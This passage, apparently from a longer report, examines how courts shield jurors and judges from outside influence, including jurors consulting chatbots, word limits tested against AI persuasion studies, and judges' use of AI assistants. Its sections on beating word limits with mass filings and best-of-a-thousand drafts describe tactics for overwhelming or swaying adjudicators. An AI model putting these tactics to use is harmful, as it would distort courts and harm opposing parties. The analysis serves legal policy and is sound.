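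The judge's reason for excluding evidence also affects whether jurors disregard it. Kassin and Sommers (1997) played mock jurors a taped confession that the judge ruled out. When the judge said the tape was barely audible, the jurors decided much as people who had never heard it did. They were more likely to use it when the judge said the police had obtained it illegally. They seem to have based their decision on whether they thought the confession was reliable.

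Telling jurors to disregard information can draw their attention to it. In a Chicago experiment from the 1950s, mock juries decided how much an injured person should receive after a car accident. They awarded an average of $33,000 when the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when he mentioned that he was insured. When he mentioned it and the judge told them to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000.

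Psychologists offer two main explanations for why telling jurors to disregard evidence can backfire. People who try to avoid a thought have to keep checking for it, which brings it to mind. They may also resent being told what they can consider. Wolf and Montgomery (1977) found some support for the resentment explanation. A more forceful instruction made mock jurors rely more on the excluded testimony and say that they wanted to use it. But in many experiments admonitions had no effect, and in a few they helped.

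Warning people about bias in general does not seem to work either. A federal court in Washington State made a video to teach jurors about their unconscious biases. *Trial by Tabloid* (2022) tested the video on 330 students who, about nine days earlier, had read either publicity about a murder case or unrelated articles. The video did not reduce the effect of the publicity.

Questioning prospective jurors can also fail to reveal bias. *Pretrial Publicity, Voir Dire, and Challenges for Cause* (2013) explains that people recognise that bias affects others but tend not to see it in themselves, so an honest juror may promise to be fair and be wrong. *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024) notes that many judges believe they can rehabilitate jurors who have followed the coverage, but they typically cannot.

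### How many jurors look up their case?

Telling jurors not to look for information is more realistic than telling them to forget it. Most seem to comply. In Cheryl Thomas's (2010) survey of 668 jurors from 62 English trials, 5 percent of those in ordinary cases and 12 percent of those in high-profile ones admitted looking for information about their case online.

At those rates, if jurors decide independently whether to look, 46 percent of twelve-member juries in ordinary cases and 78 percent in high-profile cases would include at least one juror who looked. The true rates may be higher, because Thomas was asking people to admit breaking a rule.

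English law now backs up its warning to jurors with punishment. In 2012 a court jailed a juror for six months after she looked up a defendant and told the other jurors about an old rape allegation. Since 2015, it has been a crime for jurors to research a case during the trial, with a maximum sentence of two years, and judges can order jurors to hand over their devices.

### What sequestration costs

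Sequestration does not depend on jurors' self-control. The court pays for their rooms, meals and guards, and the jurors stay away from home and work while it lasts. Courts often have to excuse people who care for children or would lose their wages, which makes the jury less representative. Until 2001, New York required juries in serious criminal cases to stay in hotels during deliberations. That year it left the decision to judges.

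The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial spent more than eight months of 1995 in a hotel. Deputies supervised the jurors' calls and cut stories about the case out of their newspapers. Most jurors protested when the judge replaced three of those deputies, and ten jurors left before the end. The rest reached a verdict in under four hours. Critics of sequestration suspect that sequestered jurors hurry so they can go home. One quick verdict cannot establish this, and neither could comparing sequestered juries with others, because judges sequester juries only in unusual cases.

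A sequestered jury also depends heavily on its guards. In *Turner v. Louisiana* (1965), the two deputy sheriffs who guarded the jury for three days were also the main prosecution witnesses. They ate with the jurors, drove them around and ran errands for them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, even though nobody had shown that the deputies discussed the case with the jurors. The next year it overturned another conviction because a bailiff had told jurors that the defendant was guilty. If a party can influence the guards, sequestration can make the problem worse, because the jurors hear from nobody else.

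### Jurors and chatbots in 2026

On 16 June 2026, jurors' online research stopped two American trials. One was in Dallas, Georgia, where Lacy Boles was accused of murdering her husband in 2019. A prospective juror asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others waiting to be questioned. The judge held that person in contempt, released the group and moved the trial to November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026).

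The other trial concerned the mauling of a housekeeper by a security dog at the singer Chris Brown's home in Los Angeles. A juror searched the internet despite the judge's warnings and told other jurors what he had found. *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct* (Curcio, 2026) reports that a second pool of jurors was already waiting, so the court expected to restart within two days.

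Both jurors had told other people what they found. A juror who asks a chatbot and keeps quiet is much harder to catch. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) reports no known case of a court overturning a civil verdict because a juror used AI, and suggests that such use has gone undetected.

A device ban makes research harder but can be difficult to enforce. Massachusetts forbids jurors to use phones during deliberations. In September, the jury deadlocked in the trial of Lindsay Clancy, who had killed her three children. Her lawyer then alleged that the one juror who favoured conviction had used a phone. The allegation is unproven. Casey (2026), in *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror who wanted*, reports that the lawyer asked for the juror's calls and texts from the days of deliberations. Such records would probably not show a question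 to a chatbot.

Jurors can also use AI to help them write. In a Florida trial over opioid sales, a juror sent the judge a note complaining about another juror's behaviour, apparently written with the help of Google's Gemini. The judge later declared a mistrial because the jury was deadlocked, not because of the AI, according to ABA Journal's *Judge declares mistrial in opioid case with deadlocked, squabbling jury*. But the note described what had happened in the jury room, so the juror had presumably typed some of that into Gemini. If Google had been a party to the case, which it was not, a juror would have sent a party an account of the jury's secret deliberations.

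Courts have been slow to mention AI in jury instructions. The Ninth Circuit's instructions, as posted in August 2026, list Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and other platforms but not chatbots. Their bans on research and on discussing the case through any "website or application" almost certainly cover chatbots, but a juror who asks ChatGPT what "negligence" means may not think so. National Law Review advises lawyers to request instructions that name generative AI and to ask prospective jurors about their use of it.

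Instructions that name chatbots might give some jurors the idea of using one. That risk seems small, since half of Americans have used one, according to National Law Review's figures. The experiments in which instructions backfired also mostly concerned information jurors had already heard, not a source they could still avoid.

### A private answer that can argue back

A juror who searches online for the attack on Hugging Face gets a list of web pages. The lawyers can find the same pages, show them to the judge and argue about whether they prejudiced the juror. A chatbot writes a new answer for one person, perhaps drawing on that person's earlier conversations, and may answer differently the next time. If the juror objects that OpenAI could not have known what its agents would do, the chatbot can respond.

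A chatbot's answer may also seem more authoritative than a web page. National Law Review points out that jurors probably recognise a Wikipedia article as informal, whereas a chatbot's explanation of the law sounds professional even if it describes another state's rules or cites an invented case. The judge has not approved the explanation, and no lawyer can cross-examine the chatbot.

Chatbots have weakened admonitions that were already weak. Jurors can disobey more easily because they can get a summary of the whole case during a short break. A chatbot's persuasive answer is also harder to disregard, since the mock jurors who heard the taped confession set it aside only when they had reason to think it unreliable. Even obedient jurors may come across outside information by accident. The Ninth Circuit tells them to turn away from anything about the case, but AI summaries now appear at the top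 of search results and inside other programs, so a juror who looks up the courthouse's address might see one about the trial.

Delay and a change of venue protect a jury from a fast or persuasive party if its publicity is local and fades, but not from a party that is present everywhere. Oklahoma City and Denver had different newspapers, but people in both cities now use the same few AI assistants, which will still describe a case four years later. Two of the Court's reasons in *Skilling*, the size of Houston and the years that had passed, would offer little reassurance if a popular assistant's account of the case were slanted.

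Questioning jurors also becomes less useful when they use AI assistants. A judge can read the newspaper coverage of a case and ask jurors about it, but nobody can read everything an assistant has told each juror, and the jurors may not remember it. A court could ask to see their conversations, but few people would then willingly serve on a jury.

Physical separation still works against AI systems, because a chatbot cannot reach a juror whose phone is in a locker, however quick or convincing it is. A device ban protects jurors only during the court day, and sequestration extends that protection to the evenings. Neither affects what jurors absorbed from a chatbot before the trial.

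When the developer is a party, a judge might also order it to have its assistant decline questions about the case until the verdict. The Supreme Court said in *Sheppard* that the judge could have similarly limited what the parties, lawyers and witnesses told the press. An order to the developer would protect jurors from its account of the case, but it would also prevent everyone else from getting the assistant's answers about a trial of public importance. An American court would have to decide whether such an order violated the constitutional right to free speech.

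## Limits on the length and pace of argument

Even a jury isolated in a hotel hears everything the parties say in court, so courts protect the adjudicator's attention by limiting how much the parties can say. They cap the words in a brief (a written argument), the pages in a motion (a request for a ruling), the minutes a lawyer may speak and sometimes the hours a trial may last.

### Current limits in American courts

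The table gives the main limits in the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure (2016), which bind the federal appeals courts, and in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026).

| | Federal appeals courts | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Request to hear a case | 5,200 words | 9,000 words |
| Main brief | 13,000 words | 13,000 words |
| Reply brief | 6,500 words | 6,000 words |
| Amicus brief | Half the length of a party's main brief | 8,000 or 9,000 words, depending on who files it |
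| Request to reconsider a ruling | 3,900 words | 3,000 words |
| Oral argument | Each court decides, commonly 10 to 20 minutes a side | 30 minutes and one lawyer a side |

Footnotes count towards the word limits, but tables of contents and appendices do not. A party can ask for more space, though such requests are "not favored" under the Supreme Court's rules. The appeals courts' limit on amicus briefs may change. Two committee chairs asked the Supreme Court in March to drop one set of amendments (Dever and Eid, 2026, *Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32*), and a committee approved a revised version in June, according to U.S. Courts' *David DeMatteo (24-AP-A)*.

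A motion in a federal appeals court can be up to 5,200 words long, or 20 pages if the party writes it by hand. In trial courts, the limits vary by district and by judge. The federal court in San Francisco allows 25 pages for most motions. Federal judges can also limit the time for presenting evidence, and some use a chess clock, which counts a side's time whenever its lawyer is questioning a witness. When the games company Epic took Apple to trial in 2021, each side had 45 hours.

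### From five days to half an hour

Early Supreme Court lawyers argued without a time limit and gave the justices little in writing. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), a case about Congress's power over trade between states, argument took 20 hours over five days, according to KALW (2011). Accounts of how long argument lasted in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) range from four days to nine.

The accounts also disagree about when the limits began. *A Pictorial History of Oral Argument* (Cushman, 2021) places the first limit soon after the Court started requiring printed briefs in 1829. It allowed two lawyers per side and two hours per lawyer, for a total of eight hours. KALW and the ABA Journal date the first limit to 1849. Cushman dates the limit of two hours a side to 1871 and the limit of one hour a side to 1918, while KALW dates the one-hour limit to 1925. Cushman and KALW both date the current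 half-hour limit to 1970.

The Court has always made exceptions. In 1955 it heard more than 13 hours of argument on how to enforce its ruling against segregated schools. Arguments have grown longer again, as Feldman shows in *The long and short of Supreme Court oral arguments*. The average was 54 to 57 minutes around 1990 and 87 minutes in the 2024–25 term. Over a longer period, the number of cases the Court hears each year fell from 150 or more to between 60 and 70.

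### Efficiency and a level playing field

This history fits the usual explanation that the limits are meant for efficiency. KALW attributes the 1849 limit to a growing caseload, and the justices relaxed their timekeeping once they had fewer cases to hear.

Limits also stop a richer party from winning by writing more. A company with a hundred lawyers gets the same 13,000 words on appeal as a tenant with one. The company can still buy better research and writing, but it can't overwhelm the tenant's argument with a brief ten times as long.

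In 1998, the committee that rewrote *Rule 32* of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure replaced the 50-page limit on briefs with a limit of 14,000 words "to create a level playing field". Lawyers with good word-processing software had learned to squeeze more text onto each page. The committee was worried about typefaces, but its reasoning extends to any technology that lets one side produce more argument than the other. The fast tier of GPT-6 Astra, which produces about 13,500 words a minute, could fill today's limit of 13,000 words in less than a minute.

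### The Hackenburg experiments

Limiting how much argument a judge receives protects the judge from persuasion only if more argument is more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November) provides the best evidence that it is, from four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and then rated it again. Participants did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

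The strongest human persuaders were debaters from world championships. They chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later analysis that pooled the first two experiments, the gap was 6.0 points.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. The tool did not close the gap, and the researchers also tested an AI that had to write about as briefly and reply about as slowly as a debater.

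| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a reply | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | |

AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write and reply at their pace.

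Keeping the models to that length took some work, because they followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers reset the target each day to correct for earlier messages:

next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected. If they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of the data, the next target was 45 words. A court doesn't have this difficulty, since a clerk can reject a brief that is too long.

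The unrestricted AI, which wrote more, made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no detectable difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

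Participants' ratings are consistent with this. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well the AI had understood them and how much they had enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who received more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. The researchers could not tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one that convinces a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

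AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points on policy questions. In the fourth experiment, it raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence for each £1 that participants had to give, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Fading over months offers little protection in a trial, where the verdict may come the day after closing arguments.

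### From a chat window to a courtroom

The participants were members of the public chatting with a stranger, and nobody argued the other side. A judge reads both sides' briefs and can reread a doubtful passage or ask a clerk to check it. The opposing side also has good reason to point out the kind of false claims that the participants missed. Hackenburg and colleagues list courtrooms among the settings that still need study.

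The chat program also slowed the debaters down by preventing them from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, whereas lawyers come to court with prepared arguments. The restricted AI both wrote less and replied later, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of speed. Newer models may also be able to beat people when both write the same amount.

Still, the result suggests that a word limit does more than save time. An appellant in a federal appeals court normally has 40 days to write a brief of up to 13,000 words, which a lawyer can do without help. Both sides can reach the limit, so an AI system gains nothing from being able to write more. Its speed is a bigger advantage in a live exchange, where a person has seconds to think.

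At a hearing in an employment case in November 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer used a chatbot on his phone to answer nearly all the questions from Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois. *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he read the answers aloud with no sign of checking whether they were accurate or helped his client. On 30 November, Rosenstengel responded with new guidelines that bar lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial".

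Davis (2026) reports in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* that the judge did not punish the lawyer, who told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly. She objected that he had handed a lawyer's core work to a chatbot, not that the chatbot was too persuasive. But her ban also keeps live argument at human speed. It applies only in her courtroom, lets lawyers prepare with AI, and would be harder to enforce against someone with a hidden earpiece.

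### What a short brief leaves out

Lawyers have long complained that limits cut off arguments that need space. When the judiciary proposed lowering the 14,000-word limit, the ABA Council of Appellate Lawyers formally objected and disputed the committee's view that the 1998 figure came from a mistake in converting pages to words. The limit still fell to 13,000 in 2016. Roberts writes in *New Word Limits For Federal Appellate Briefs* that the change caused "consternation among appellate practitioners". Butler Snow's *Pithy Briefs to Become Procedural Mandate* (2016) quotes the president of the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers, who pointed out that some cases have complicated facts and law.

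A case about what 700 AI agents did over two and a half days could easily be too complicated to explain within a length limit. The usual solution is to let the judge grant extra space when a case needs it. That helps if the judge can see in advance that the case is complicated, which is difficult when the party has no room to explain why.

Equal limits can also favour the side with the simpler story. If correcting a misleading claim takes five times as many words as making it, answering 2,600 words of misleading claims would use up a 13,000-word brief. The opponent would have to leave some of them unanswered to make room for its own argument. Courts can punish lawyers for lying, but misleading claims often fall short of lying.

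A tighter limit may also encourage a party to make more claims per word. In the Hackenburg experiments, the restricted AI's messages were 81 percent shorter, but the number of claims per conversation fell by only about two-thirds. Unless those conversations had many more messages, the restricted AI made more claims per word.

### The best of a thousand drafts

A limit on a brief's length does not limit the work that goes into it. A party could have an AI system write a thousand briefs, each within the limit, and file the best. A hundred copies of the fast GPT-6 Astra could produce them in about ten minutes. If each draft has a one in a thousand chance of being outstanding, a lawyer who writes three has a 0.3 percent chance of producing at least one outstanding draft, compared with 63 percent for the AI system.

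The party then has to recognise which draft is most likely to persuade the judge. Lawyers already rehearse arguments before colleagues who play the judge, and an AI system could do the same with a model trained on the judge's past rulings. Such a model would probably be only a rough guide, since even the most confident predictions based on judges' citation habits were often wrong. Using a poor model to choose among a thousand drafts mostly finds the draft that the model rates highest, which may not be the one most likely to persuade the judge.

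The restricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study only matched the debaters, so it had no obvious advantage in quality at equal length. But they did not test an AI that selects each message from a thousand versions.

### Many filings, each within the limit

Most word limits apply to each document separately. A party could file 40 motions of 5,200 words each in an appeals court, or 208,000 words in total, without exceeding the limit on any motion. A judge would need about 14 hours to read them, and the other side would have to decide which ones to answer.

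American courts are already receiving more filings from people without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil cases. The share in which the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from 11.33 percent before generative AI became widely available to 16.94 percent afterwards. In categories where the share rose especially sharply, about 13.9 percent of complaints that did not use a standard form showed signs of AI drafting, after adjustment for false alarms. The complaints with these signs came disproportionately from first-time filers, so habitual litigants do not explain them.

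Each case filed without a lawyer also produces more paperwork. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that court files from such cases had 158 percent more entries in their first 180 days in 2025 than before AI. They also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year, through software that detects AI writing. It flagged 0.1 percent of complaints from 2019 to 2022, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

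eDiscovery Today cautions that such software is often inaccurate. But hardly anyone could have written a complaint with AI before 2022, so the 0.1 percent is a fair estimate of how often the software wrongly flags a human's complaint. The 2026 figure rests on only 200 complaints and could be about five points too high or too low. State courts may be seeing more. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, leaving out debt collection.

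People who use AI to write their complaints are not winning more often. Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-written, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. The added volume has taken up courts' time without obviously changing results, though a developer with good lawyers might use volume more effectively than a first-time plaintiff.

Judges have begun to object to frivolous and irrelevant AI filings. In September a Florida appeals panel criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). In October Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

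On 18 November another Florida appeals court went further and barred a former lawyer with a fraud conviction from filing documents for himself in his case (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A lawyer could presumably still file for him, but would have to read and sign each document, so filings could again come only as fast as a person can review them. The same order against someone who can't afford a lawyer would shut them out of the case, so courts can't use it freely.

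Outsiders can also add to what judges have to read, because the Supreme Court limits the length of each amicus brief but not the number of briefs. The 2022 case that ended the constitutional right to abortion drew more than 140. At 8,000 words each, they would take about 75 hours to read. Only a lawyer admitted to practise before the Court may file one, which slows down anyone trying to automate filing, but a developer with many allies could find enough lawyers.

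### One limit for the whole case

A limit on the whole case is much harder to get around than a limit on each filing. Under the chess clock, a party that calls 40 witnesses still has only its 45 hours. The Supreme Court applies a similar rule when both sides appeal and the clerk changes the order of the briefs. The parties' combined words normally cannot exceed what the ordinary limits would have allowed. A trial court could give each side a single word limit for all its motions. It would need to raise the limit for a party that had to answer many bad motions, or the other side could file them to use up that party's words.

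With a budget like that, limits on argument pass the fast test. They partly pass the persuasive test, because much of AI's measured advantage comes from the number of claims it can make, but a party can still choose those claims extremely well. A court that relied on AI summaries to cope with longer filings would lose part of this protection.

Evaluators and auditors of AI models could use similar limits. A developer can send an auditor thousands of pages written by its own models, and an auditor with a fixed number of hours will read whatever comes first. A contract could limit the length of the developer's written case and let the auditor choose which supporting files to open. Limits on answer length would also help with automated graders, since the graders in the medical study tended to rank longer answers higher.

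Word limits don't protect judges from the influence of a party's AI system that they use themselves, because the limits cover only what a party files or says in the case. If a judge asks a defendant's chatbot 50 questions about how AI agents work, and the answers average 294 words, the judge reads 14,700 words from the defendant's product. That is more than the defendant could put in its main brief on appeal.

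## AI assistants used by judges

Judges may discuss a case privately with their law clerks, the junior lawyers who research the law and draft rulings, because clerks work for the court. An AI assistant can do much of the same work, but the company that owns it may be a party in a case before the judge.

### Clerks and assistants compared

Clerks can affect the outcome of cases, so courts apply some of the same rules to clerks as to judges. Bonica and colleagues found in 2019 that US Supreme Court justices sometimes voted differently when they hired clerks with different politics.

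| | Law clerk | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | The judge | The judge, a clerk or the court, or a legal database that adds one to its search page |
| Who pays? | The government | The court or the user, or nobody if the version is free |
| What duties bind it? | A code of conduct, which requires confidentiality and bars work on a case in which the clerk has a financial interest | None of its own, though its maker has duties under contract and law |
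| Who can question it? | The judge | The judge, though its explanation may leave out what shaped the answer |
| Can an outsider change it during a case? | No | Yes, its maker can replace the model or edit its standing instructions |

A judge has much less control over an AI assistant than over a law clerk. A clerk who has accepted a job at a law firm can tell the judge, who then keeps the clerk away from that firm's cases. The judge can also ask why a draft left out an argument, and can dismiss a clerk who hid a conflict of interest. The company that makes an AI assistant can change it for every judge at once, for ordinary commercial reasons, without telling any court. A judge who asks the same question in March and June may get different answers and not know that the model has changed.

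### What American judges use AI for

In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed 502 randomly chosen federal judges, and 112 replied. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that 61.6 percent of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Most of these users did so only occasionally. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* reports that 22.4 percent of respondents used AI daily or weekly.

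Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5 percent. Only 1.8 percent, or about two judges, used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents for the case file, and the same share said they used it to "make decisions".

An AI assistant may influence a judge more by doing research than by drafting rulings, even though research sounds safer. A judge reviewing a draft already knows the case and roughly what the ruling should contain, but a judge researching an unfamiliar area of law may not notice that an important case is missing. Invented cases are easier to catch than missing ones. One judge described a clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question, in which ten of the eleven cases cited were fake.

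The most popular tools were those of the legal database Westlaw, used by 38.4 percent of judges, and ChatGPT, used by 28.6 percent. At that rate, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one of three randomly chosen federal judges has used ChatGPT for judicial work. Other judges may rely on OpenAI's models through legal products built on them.

Judges do not always know whether their staff use AI. One wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." About a fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, a third permitted or encouraged it, and a quarter had no official policy.

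The survey's margin of error is about nine percentage points, but the low response rate is a bigger problem. The true share of invited judges who used AI could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the 390 who did not reply used it, to 91 percent, if all of them did. Judges with strong views may have been more likely to answer, and some may have been reluctant to admit using AI.

The wording of the questions also seems to have affected the answers. When asked about particular tasks, 50.9 percent of judges said they did not use AI in their work, yet only 38.4 percent said they had never used any of the listed tools. Some may not think of a Westlaw search as using AI. The survey did not cover state judges, who hear most American cases, and its results are now a year old.

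### The trial in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested an AI assistant on 1,559 trial judges, about half of all those in Pakistan. They built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with the country's judicial academy, and it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and gives the model the ten most relevant passages. The model writes an answer with footnotes citing them.

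JudgeGPT also has standing instructions to help with research, drafting and similar tasks, and to cite only the cases it receives. These instructions are harmless, and the researchers have published them, but judges cannot see or edit them in the tool.

The researchers assigned judges at random to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Training | Extra logins per judge, compared with no access | Extra prompts per judge |
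|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT with general training | 180 | A general course on technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| No access | 182 | The same general course | | |

Court records gave only district totals, so the researchers measured output by comparing districts where more or fewer judges had both the tool and the targeted training. In the median district, where about 20 percent of judges had both, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1 percent, a result the researchers call suggestive.

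The estimated gain in resolved cases is surprisingly large, at about 32 percent for a district where every judge had the tool and the training. The average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month, so this would mean about 36 more. But judges in the targeted-training group sent only about 22 prompts a month. Perhaps each prompt saved a great deal of time, or these judges taught colleagues what they had learned. The comparison between districts may also reflect other differences between them, and it cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the course.

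In nearly 60 percent of prompts, the judge asked for an explanation of law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge delegated more of the job, such as assessing which decision was right or producing the reasoning for it.

In the JudgeGPT trial, Mehmood and colleagues checked the language of rulings for bias about gender and religion and found little change. They did not test whether JudgeGPT shifted outcomes towards any kind of party, such as employers, banks, tenants or the government.

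The appeal rate would not reveal such a shift. If landlords started winning 55 of every 100 disputes with tenants instead of 50, and both sides appealed 2 percent of their losses, the appeal rate would still be 2 percent.

A similar trial could test for a shift directly if the courts recorded who won each case. Reliably detecting a change of one percentage point in how often landlords win would take roughly 39,000 landlord cases in each group, and more if judges differ a lot from one another. The 182 judges without access each decide 115 cases a month, so together they decide that many cases of all kinds in about two months, and a national court system could run the test. The test would not work for lawsuits against AI developers, because there are too few of them.

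### The Wingate case

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes many errors in his order. The order listed as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been part of the case. It attributed four phrases to the law that are not in it, and cited statements from four people who may not exist. It also said, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law, a claim that would have helped the plaintiffs show harm.

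The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The court then replaced the order with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. It refused to restore the original to the public file and called the mistakes "clerical".

In October the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked whether AI had been used. Wingate (2025) replied that a clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with drafting, and that an early draft had gone into the file without the usual review. He wrote that he had removed the draft from public view so that nobody would cite it in later cases. A second clerk would now check every draft, and staff would attach printed copies of all the cases it cited.

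The corrected order still cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025, but it stayed in the order. The state appealed a later order in which Wingate again blocked the law. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

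On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, threw out the later order and sent the case to a different judge. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the panel wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. The panel's reasons included both the invented material and what it saw as Wingate's misreading of Supreme Court precedents. It imposed no penalty and did not decide whether the state law is constitutional.

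The errors came to light because the state's lawyers checked. They knew who was suing their clients, so they could easily spot invented plaintiffs. They had also filed a copy of the original order with a later motion, and the panel called itself "lucky" that they had.

A party can check names and citations in a published order, but it never sees the research answers that the judge read. If one of those answers left out the best precedent for the state, the state's lawyers would have had nothing to check. The new procedure in Wingate's chambers has the same gap, because printing every cited case does not reveal a case that the software left out.

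### Rules in the United States, England and Brazil

The US federal courts issued interim guidance to judges and staff in July 2025 but did not publish it, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised the guidance in a letter to the Senate, which is how the public knows about it. The guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that users verify everything AI produces, and reminds them that they are accountable for the result. It recommends only that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. The letter's summary does not mention conflicts of interest involving AI companies, or any duty to keep a record of what a judge asked the AI.

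A federal task force expects to make more recommendations within the next year. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving a prominent project to write court rules for AI.

States have their own rules. California requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on its use, but the requirement covers judges only for tasks other than deciding cases (Hill, 2025, *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*). A separate advisory standard covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases.

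In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges, their clerks and other support staff. It holds judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. Colin Birss, the judge in charge of AI policy, stresses this principle in a statement quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025). Judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. In October 2026, the Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* added that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making", subject to strict safeguards and testing.

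The English courts have also given judges a standard tool, secure versions of Microsoft Copilot, according to *Courts*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Sackman, 2025). The security is meant to protect the courts' data, but it does not help in a case against Microsoft, because any replacement judge would have the same product.

Brazil has gone further on record-keeping. Under Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in 2025, judges who use generative AI to help write a ruling can choose whether to mention it, but the court's system must automatically record the use so that officials can monitor and audit it. The record need not include the judge's prompts or the model's answers. The resolution also forbids judges to let AI decide cases without their review, and it bars outside models from processing confidential case material unless it has been anonymised.

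These rules mainly address false output and leaked data, the problems that have embarrassed courts so far, and do little about influence on judges. A losing party in any of the three countries may never learn that an AI model helped with the ruling, or that its opponent made the model. Recusal law may sometimes cover a judge's use of a party's product, but only if somebody knows about it.

### A two-week course and an eight-week chatbot

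A company can also influence judges before it is a party to any case. The best evidence comes from an economics course for American federal judges that ran from 1976 to 1998. Its founder, Henry Manne, invited all federal judges to a two-week programme at a beachside hotel, with expenses paid and families welcome. Businesses and conservative foundations provided much of the money. Manne recalled that he asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, in a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust law, and that ten paid within weeks.

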